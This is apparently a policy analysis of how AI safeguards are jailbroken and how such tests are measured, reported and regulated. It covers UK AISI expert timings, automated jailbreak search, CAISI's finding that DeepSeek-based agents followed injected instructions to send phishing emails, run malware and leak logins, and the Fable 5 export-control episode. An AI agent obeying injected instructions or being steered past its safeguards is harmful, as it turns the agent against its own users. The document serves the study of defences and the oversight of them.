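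The gap exists because developers have focused on a narrow set of harms. A monitoring model trained to detect requests about biological weapons gives no protection against requests for help with other harms. Biological misuse may also be easier to block, according to the AI Security Institute, because a strict filter would interfere with fewer harmless uses. Developers' narrow focus explains a pattern Davies describes, in which a new model looks very robust in its system card but people are soon posting its toxic output online. Coverage is uneven even within a single category of misuse, where the institute found that a model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

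In 2025 the AI Security Institute saw early signs that leaving harmful material out of the training data could help safeguard open-weight models. It has since tested this on open-weight protein models, and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective but would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its robustness. The institute tested a view that some people held when Davies entered the field, that smarter models would understand when someone was manipulating them. It plotted each model's resistance to attacks from a public competition, which it ran with Gray Swan, against the model's score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in the score account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better on average,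 but a capable model can also be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

The competition measured attack success rates, not break times, so its data can't directly explain why one model lasted five hours and another thirty minutes. But the data do make it unsafe to assume that next year's model will be harder to break just because it is more capable, so testers have to attack it to find out.

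### An attacker nobody can ban

The attacker in these tests is a professional who spends hours trying to get reliable help with one type of severe harm. In the tests of OpenAI's models, the attacker also had support that no criminal would get.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that from May 2025, UK AISI worked with unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and with versions of the models that lacked some guardrails. Its testers could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the testers again had the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

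This access is granted to make the search faster. The 2025 work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about gaps that could let harmful content through without triggering moderation. But the access also means that the six-hour figure does not predict how long an outsider would need. Towards the end of the 2025 work, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have attracted attention and eventually lost the account.

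How much protection account bans add depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose developing an attack sets off 1,000 flags and the developer bans an account after 20. The attacker then needs 50 accounts, which is more of a nuisance for a lone amateur than for a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk. If reports gave the number of flags alongside the hours an expert needed, readers could judge far better how hard the safeguards would be for an ordinary attacker to break.

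The hours may also make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose bans and missing information made the search ten times as long, turning six hours into 60, and a willing expert charged $200 an hour. The search would cost $12,000, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice. The novice would still have to find such an expert and explain what the jailbreak was for.

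### How much one timing can show

How long any search takes depends heavily on luck, since a tester may find the right idea within a few hours or spend two days on the wrong one. The simplest model assumes that the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long the search has gone on. Under that model, a single result of seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere between about 2 and 276 hours.

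The same model gives a quick check on the comparisons in the table. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + *r*).

The chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 42-fold one between ten minutes and seven hours is 1 in 43, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For the tenfold gap between two developers' models, the chance is 1 in 11, or 2 in 11 if either developer could have come out ahead. With only one timing for each model, the tenfold gap is weak evidence that one company's safeguards are better than the other's.

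Even the 1 in 43 is somewhat generous, because the institute chose that pair to illustrate a trend, and a team that has timed many systems is more likely to find an extreme pair than one that has timed only two. But the institute also bases its view that some safeguards have improved on its staff's two years of attacking these systems and their knowledge of which defences the companies added.

The result also depends on what the testers already know. They broke the earlier model in ten minutes because they started with a working attack, so that figure is closer to the time needed to look up an attack than to discover one. If the attack had not been public, the earlier model might have lasted much longer, which would have made the 40-fold improvement smaller. In the seven-hour test, the team drew on what it had learned from earlier systems, and equally clever newcomers would probably have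 needed longer.

A comparison meant to estimate risk should include the public attack, because real attackers can look things up too. Measuring how much the safeguards themselves have improved would require giving both models to testers with the same knowledge and repeating the test several times. That would be expensive, and each repetition would need new people because testers can't forget an attack.

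### From hours to a rate over users

OpenAI's July card includes something close to a true rate over users. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations from people who allow such use, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimates that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The card also reports that UK AISI often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. These two results don't conflict, and neither could be worked out from the other.

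To estimate how many users will get dangerous help from the hours an expert needs to break the safeguards, one would also need to know how many people try, how long they keep trying and whether they share what they find. For example, a service might have ten million users, 100 of whom want help with a weapon and will spend time getting it. Perhaps all 100 would succeed if a break took ten minutes, but only ten if it took seven hours. The longer time would keep 90 people from getting help with a weapon, even though the share of users who get dangerous help would fall by only 0.0009 percentage points, which no survey of ordinary traffic would detect.

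The institute times only the first break, and sharing the attack can quickly erase the added protection. Once someone posts an attack that took seven hours to develop, the next person may need only ten minutes, as the testers did with the earlier model. The protection therefore depends on how soon the developer notices the attack and repairs the safeguard. If the repair takes a month, other people may be able to break the safeguard in ten minutes throughout that month.

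The AI Security Institute claims only that strong safeguards give defenders time to prepare. Any given level of AI ability gets cheaper to build every year, so someone will eventually offer it without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the best and most widely used models delay that moment, and the institute calls the delay an "adaptation buffer".

For hacking, open-weight models seem to lag closed ones only briefly. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. An attacker who can't break a closed model's safeguards today can wait half a year and download a similar model, whose refusals an expert can remove in minutes. Raising the time needed to break the closed model's safeguards from seven hours to seventy wouldn't stop that attacker, but it would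 still matter a good deal during those months, and for anything the newest closed models can do that open ones can't.

### When a machine does the searching

Expert hours are a sensible unit only while experts do the searching. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming one of Anthropic's defensive methods, and made 198,000 attempts, without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. If each hour had offered the same chance of success, the average time to a universal jailbreak would be at least about 570 hours, at 95% confidence.

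That is probably too flattering, because the hours are a total over the whole exercise, and ten people who each spend an hour on the same obvious ideas don't search as deeply as one person who spends ten. In February, UK AISI also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it describes as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS notes that closed models had been hard to jailbreak partly because attackers couldn't see their internal parameters.

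With a tool like that, the expert spends most of their time building it, and each further break takes computing power and requests. A reported time of "six hours" would then leave out most of the effort or exaggerate it, depending on whether it includes building the tool. The number of flags the attack sets off would also matter more, since an automated search can send far more requests than a person typing.

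Experts are still needed alongside automated testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak it found, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark with the safeguards active, and none after repairs. UK AISI nevertheless found new universal jailbreaks in each round. A developer that has blocked its own best attack may therefore know little about how well its safeguards will resist the next one.

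### A jailbreak anyone can find

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, considers an attacker who makes much less effort. It compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI added a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

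This attacker has no special skill or access. They find a known jailbreak, paste in a request and don't adapt their approach. The test measures how often the attack works, as most system cards do. Luck affects this rate less than it affects the institute's time estimate in hours, because the rate comes from many requests and the estimate comes from a single search.

If each attacker asked 20 harmful questions, an amateur using the common jailbreak would get about 19 answers from DeepSeek's model and one or two from an American one. The UK expert, after seven hours of work on a well-defended model, would get about 18, close to what the amateur got from DeepSeek's model. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it explains how CAISI could find American models hard to jailbreak while UK AISI was breaking every system it tried.

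OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models against this technique, so the 8% is weak evidence about new techniques. It is still useful because most people who misuse a chatbot will try what they can find online, and a developer that leaves a famous jailbreak working has chosen not to fix it.

CAISI's set-up may have widened the gap a little. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of using the developers' services. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not available for download. Any filters DeepSeek applies to its own service would not have been active. The 94% figure is therefore the right one for a company that downloads and runs the model, but someone using DeepSeek's website might find the safeguards harder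 to break.

The comparison also has a political side. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the dominance of American AI. Researchers outside government have since found the same weakness in a newer model, which makes it harder to suspect CAISI of picking a jailbreak that suited the message. In *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI in 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that the testers made plainly, yet low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

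V4-Pro would therefore score 100% on a compliance test of plain requests, higher than Fable 5.1 scored on Anthropic's test. A buyer who saw only that score would not know what a beginner could do with the model.

CAISI also tested prompt injection. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. This may be the more worrying result for a business, because the victims are its own employees or customers. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, so, as with Google's score changes, the business can't tell how often its agents would be hijacked.

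In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That finding doesn't measure how readily Kimi K3 refuses requests, so it can't be compared with DeepSeek's 94%.

CAISI's staff can also act as the expert attackers. In July 2025 they attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two previously unknown security flaws. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The 50% success rate then no longer applied, so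 the test was valuable for the fix it led to.

### Who decides what readers see

Developers give the institutes access by agreement. OpenAI describes its arrangements with both institutes as voluntary. UK AISI also works with Anthropic, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes testing safeguards.

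Neither institute certifies models. UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice. If a system card mentions either institute, readers can infer that the institute's staff had access to the model, but not that they approved its release.

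OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 indicate that it used UK AISI's findings to repair safeguards, but that a universal jailbreak did not by itself delay either launch. After UK AISI broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to them. The institute could not check whether the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model anyway. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks the institute had reported, and launched the model even though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

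This is consistent with OpenAI's aim of making such jailbreaks hard to find. But the institute's timings are the most direct test of that aim, and OpenAI hasn't published how many hours would be too few. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a few hours with privileged access and no bans correspond to weeks for an outsider, but this can't be confirmed without measuring how long an outsider takes.

The Trends Report hides the names of models and developers, and the AI Security Institute says it isn't meant to compare them. A buyer can learn that experts broke the safeguards of one recent model in 30 minutes and another in five hours, but can't tell which models they were. Hiding the names presumably helps keep companies willing to open their systems to testing. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download its models' weights, and it published the results under the company's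 name. NIST's announcement combines the jailbreak results for the American models into one figure.

When a system card includes a finding about a named model's safeguards, the wording is the developer's. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It gave no hours, success rate or description of the attacker, so this finding can't be compared with the institute's timings for OpenAI's models.

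UK AISI's results can also be missing from a later model's card. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 describe the institute's jailbreaks, but the section on jailbreak testing in the September card for GPT-6 Astra covers only work by OpenAI, SecureBio and four private firms. UK AISI did study Astra's behaviour that month, in simulated attacks on software supply chains. Readers cannot tell from the jailbreak section whether the institute's experts also tried to break Astra's safeguards or, if they did, how long they needed.

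## United States federal action and state law: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the duty to publish

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can stop a developer from releasing a model, but the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, came close to doing so in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the department put the model under export controls, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. One reported jailbreak prompted the decision, and no published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify export controls.

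### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with the less restricted Mythos 5. At launch, the company claimed that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak and that the classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that UK AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

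These claims did not rule out narrower jailbreaks, and some were soon reported. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives that Fable 5 had supposedly given. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replies that some of the answers came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information already public.

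Amazon's report had far greater consequences. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Nolan cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government asked.

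The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic says that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also says that the company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

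At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

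### The government's reasons

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-June, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Much of what outsiders know comes from social media posts, unnamed officials and a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

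The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic says that officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If it strongly influenced the decision, the episode is weaker evidence of how officials judge jailbreaks than it first appears.

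Officials also described the jailbreak as much worse than Anthropic did. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

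The public evidence favours Anthropic, though Anthropic produced most of it. After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

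Officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The answers would show whether the officials and Anthropic were talking about the same result.

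### Uplift and the possibility of worse

Anthropic judged the bypass by its uplift, meaning how much it would help an attacker who can already use any other tool on the market. By this measure, an answer from Fable 5 matters only if the attacker couldn't get it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi. An American export control can't take Kimi, a Chinese developer's model, off the market, so removing Fable 5 would leave this attacker about as well equipped as before.

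Fortune (2026) reports that the administration was not persuaded by this argument. An official quoted by Nolan said other models didn't pose the same risk because they hadn't exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On this view, a bypass is dangerous because of the capabilities the safeguard restricts, even if the first person to use it gains nothing of value. The attacker in Lutnick's letter is a foreign intelligence service, which would have the staff and patience to develop a limited bypass into a broader one.

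That is a sensible worry about a model that is better at hacking than nearly all human experts. But Amazon's results don't show whether the technique would also work on harder tasks. A direct test would apply the same technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability and officials say it did, but neither has published such a test. The vulnerabilities Amazon did find would be of very little use to an intelligence service, which could find simple flaws by itself.

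A licence rule for foreign nationals was also a poor match for the threat, since it would block a Canadian nurse but not an American criminal using the jailbreak. The order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals from Americans. Export control experts quoted by Dawn also doubted that the rules apply, since people use these models remotely and the developer doesn't export anything.

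Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. UK AISI's results support this warning, since its testers regularly find universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The official's capability threshold would exempt weaker models from such a rule, but developers of the strongest ones would face a standard nobody can meet. In practice the administration was more lenient, since it accepted a repair.

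Counting bypasses also penalises developers who block more requests. Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a user who gets slightly past them usually gets answers only to harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the requests in Amazon's bypass fell within it. GPT-5.5 did the same work without a bypass, so there was no jailbreak to report. A developer who wanted to avoid a shutdown could reduce the number of possible bypasses by blocking less.

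### What the repair changed

Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to uses of one known technique, so it doesn't show how Fable 5 would fare against a new one. A persistent user might still get through, but Anthropic says the resulting answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The repair also did not change the model's abilities. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but the classifier detects the request and sends it to another model. That model is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 might refuse, but it could also give the user much the same answer. By Anthropic's standard, the repair removed very little uplift because there was very little to remove. It did fix the particular weakness that officials had complained about.

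The repair also blocked more requests from harmless users, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The launch figure of under 5% doesn't show the increase, because it predates the repair and combines justified blocks with mistaken ones. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model.

Even a small increase in false flags could affect many people. If 20 of a million coding sessions used Amazon's technique, and the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of the rest, it would interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions to stop 20 that Anthropic considers nearly harmless. These figures are invented, but programmers doing ordinary work will always greatly outnumber those using one jailbreak. By September Anthropic was letting the public use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what the June classifier was meant to prevent.

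### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

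An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
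| Ease of weaponization | How much work separates the technique from a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the sum into a level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. The assessor may raise the level set by the sum if it seems to understate the danger, for instance when no fix will be available soon or when the jailbreak combines with another one, but may not lower it.

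Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have rated as serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the scoring stops at CJS-0 even though the model's output is the same.

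The example also shows why the floor is useful. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth even in 2021, lowering the sum, although that one flaw put an enormous number of systems at risk. The assessor could correct the score because Anthropic lists the discovery of a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a textbook attack on databases, is rated CJS-0.

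Amazon's bypass would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report, which suggests little or no capability gain. An official who believed that the bypass gave access to all of Mythos's abilities would score the first axis high and could reach a serious rating with the same rubric. The scale would have narrowed the dispute in June to one question that both sides could test, though it wouldn't have settled it.

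Making uplift the axis that can end the scoring also builds Anthropic's side of the argument into the rules. The drawback grows as models improve, because when several developers release models with similar hacking abilities, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the others already provide. Every jailbreak might then score zero while attackers as a group became much more capable. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any of those models came out, would avoid this, but it would also keep old and harmless findings rated as severe.

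### Who does the scoring

The scale borrows from CVSS, a system that security teams have long used to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but expects the scale to repeat a known weakness of CVSS, which rates a flaw regardless of where it occurs. The same jailbreak is more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing its patching requirements on CVSS for similar reasons.

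That criticism is fair for companies deciding what to fix first. It is weaker for a regulator deciding about a general-purpose model, because such a model is used in both settings and the regulator has to consider the worst use.

The more serious objection is that developers grade themselves. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws and suggests moving the scoring to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to join. But they argue that a company that advertises its resistance to red-teaming has a motive to understate what red-teamers find. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on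 severity and repair times. Until one exists, they want outside experts to hear appeals.

Their own experience suggests that even getting a developer to respond can be an obstacle, before any grading takes place. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated.

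Anthropic has answered part of this. It calls the scale an early draft, accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect and has asked for criticism. It also opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the terms, which let anyone submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

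The floor rule offers some protection too, since a developer can't lower the total after adding up the scores. But the developer still chooses the four scores, and a zero on the first axis makes the other three irrelevant. An outside laboratory could check that axis fairly easily by giving the same tasks to other public models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's. It would need the prompts and outputs, which a developer could share in confidence.

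### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that took the opposite approach. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had delayed an earlier version, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The final order sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute notes that the order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit.

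The order bars licensing, so it can't make release depend on a jailbreak rate. It leaves the government and the developer to agree on the test method, who carries out the attacks and what counts as success. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Government testers could then attack the full system, but Anthropic hasn't committed to holding back a model if they succeed.

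The letter that placed controls on Fable 5 then imposed the kind of requirement the order had disclaimed. The R Street Institute calls the directive a mandatory pre-clearance regime with even less process than the voluntary one. The Center for American Progress, which is usually well to R Street's left, describes the result as de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration official quoted by Nolan said that any future model that crossed the Mythos threshold would have to go through the government first.

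Developers can't learn from the Fable 5 case what they would have to show. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model before launch and had approved its release. If that is right, a successful government test protected the company for three days. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls. He didn't say whether the 99% figure had been decisive, or whether 95% would have been enough.

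Anthropic wants the government to have a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. The statute would need to specify how officials should weigh a jailbreak, and the state laws contain little on this that its drafters could copy.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, review whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment, and use outside parties to assess them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent of outside involvement.

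The law lets developers decide how to do adversarial testing and doesn't specify which attacks to run, how long the attackers should have or what success rate is too high. Developers must do the testing they promise, so promising 2,000 hours of expert red-teaming for every model commits a developer to far more than promising "appropriate testing". A developer that breaks its promise can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold.

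A law that enforces only what developers choose to promise gives them a reason to be vague, because the most precise promises will tend to be the ones penalized. Once SB 53 was in force, xAI could have been in breach of its own framework if it missed the framework's 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions. The company dropped that limit in June 2026, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. SB 53 does require developers to publish a justification when they materially alter a framework.

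SB 53 also covers a narrow range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most compliance rates in a system card, such as those for harassment or self-harm, concern harms outside this definition. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A jailbreak that has caused no harm generally doesn't count as one, so Amazon's bypass would probably not have required a report.

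The law contains a version of the uplift test. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law regulates. That is stricter than the baseline in the severity scale, which lets an assessor count weaker AI models among the attacker's existing tools. Under California's definition, Anthropic could not exclude the risk from dangerous information just because GPT-5.5 would also provide it.

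New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban. Of all the provisions in these laws, the ban came closest to setting a pass mark, although a court would have had to decide what level of jailbreak resistance was reasonable.

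Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. None of the three states sets a maximum jailbreak rate or a minimum attack budget. Unlike the other two, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in a state law.

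### What an Illinois auditor could check

An auditor with access to the records could answer many questions that a system card leaves open. They could compare the published rates with the transcripts, and confirm how many hours the red-teamers worked and which safeguards were on. They could find out whether the developer picked its test prompts before or after seeing which models failed on them. When a developer and its testers disagree, as when Anthropic's contractors reported eleven breaks and Anthropic counted none, an auditor could read those sessions and give a third opinion.

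They could also check that the safeguards the developer tested were the ones it shipped, which UK AISI couldn't do for GPT-5.5. Internal documents might show whether the people who approved a release had seen the worst adversarial results and had written down beforehand what result would make them delay it.

An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can't tell whether that framework is strict enough. A company that promises little and keeps its promises would pass, and readers might take its clean report as evidence that the model is hard to break. The audit would be more informative if the auditor could commission new attacks with a stated budget and publish the results, because a developer can't prepare for attacks it hasn't seen.

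Annual audits also lag behind releases. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so a yearly report would mostly describe models that customers no longer use. It would work better for checking how a developer runs its tests from one model to the next. If outsiders found a bypass two days after launch, officials would still need someone who could repeat the developer's comparison within days.

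## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: adversarial testing as a legal duty

The European Union requires adversarial testing, whereas California, New York and Illinois mainly hold developers to the tests they have promised to run. Under the EU AI Act's Article 55, which took effect on 2 August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market.

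The article states that the testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify who should attack the model, how long they should try or how often they may succeed. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A standard protocol makes results comparable, but it is hard to keep state of the art because models soon learn to pass fixed tests. OpenAI has retired several tests for that reason.

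The Act's *Annex XI* requires the provider to document its evaluation strategy and results, its criteria and metrics, and its method for finding the model's limitations. "Where applicable", the provider must also describe in detail how it arranged internal or external adversarial testing. Article 55 requires every provider of such a model to document this testing, so the phrase "where applicable" does not exempt any of them. Under *Article 53*, the current text of the Act's documentation rules, the provider must share the documentation on request with a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

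### Which models the duty covers

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, among the models above that line. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code of practice's rules on severe risks, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models could cross the line within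 a few years. A provider whose model crosses it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and the Commission is to publish a list of covered models.

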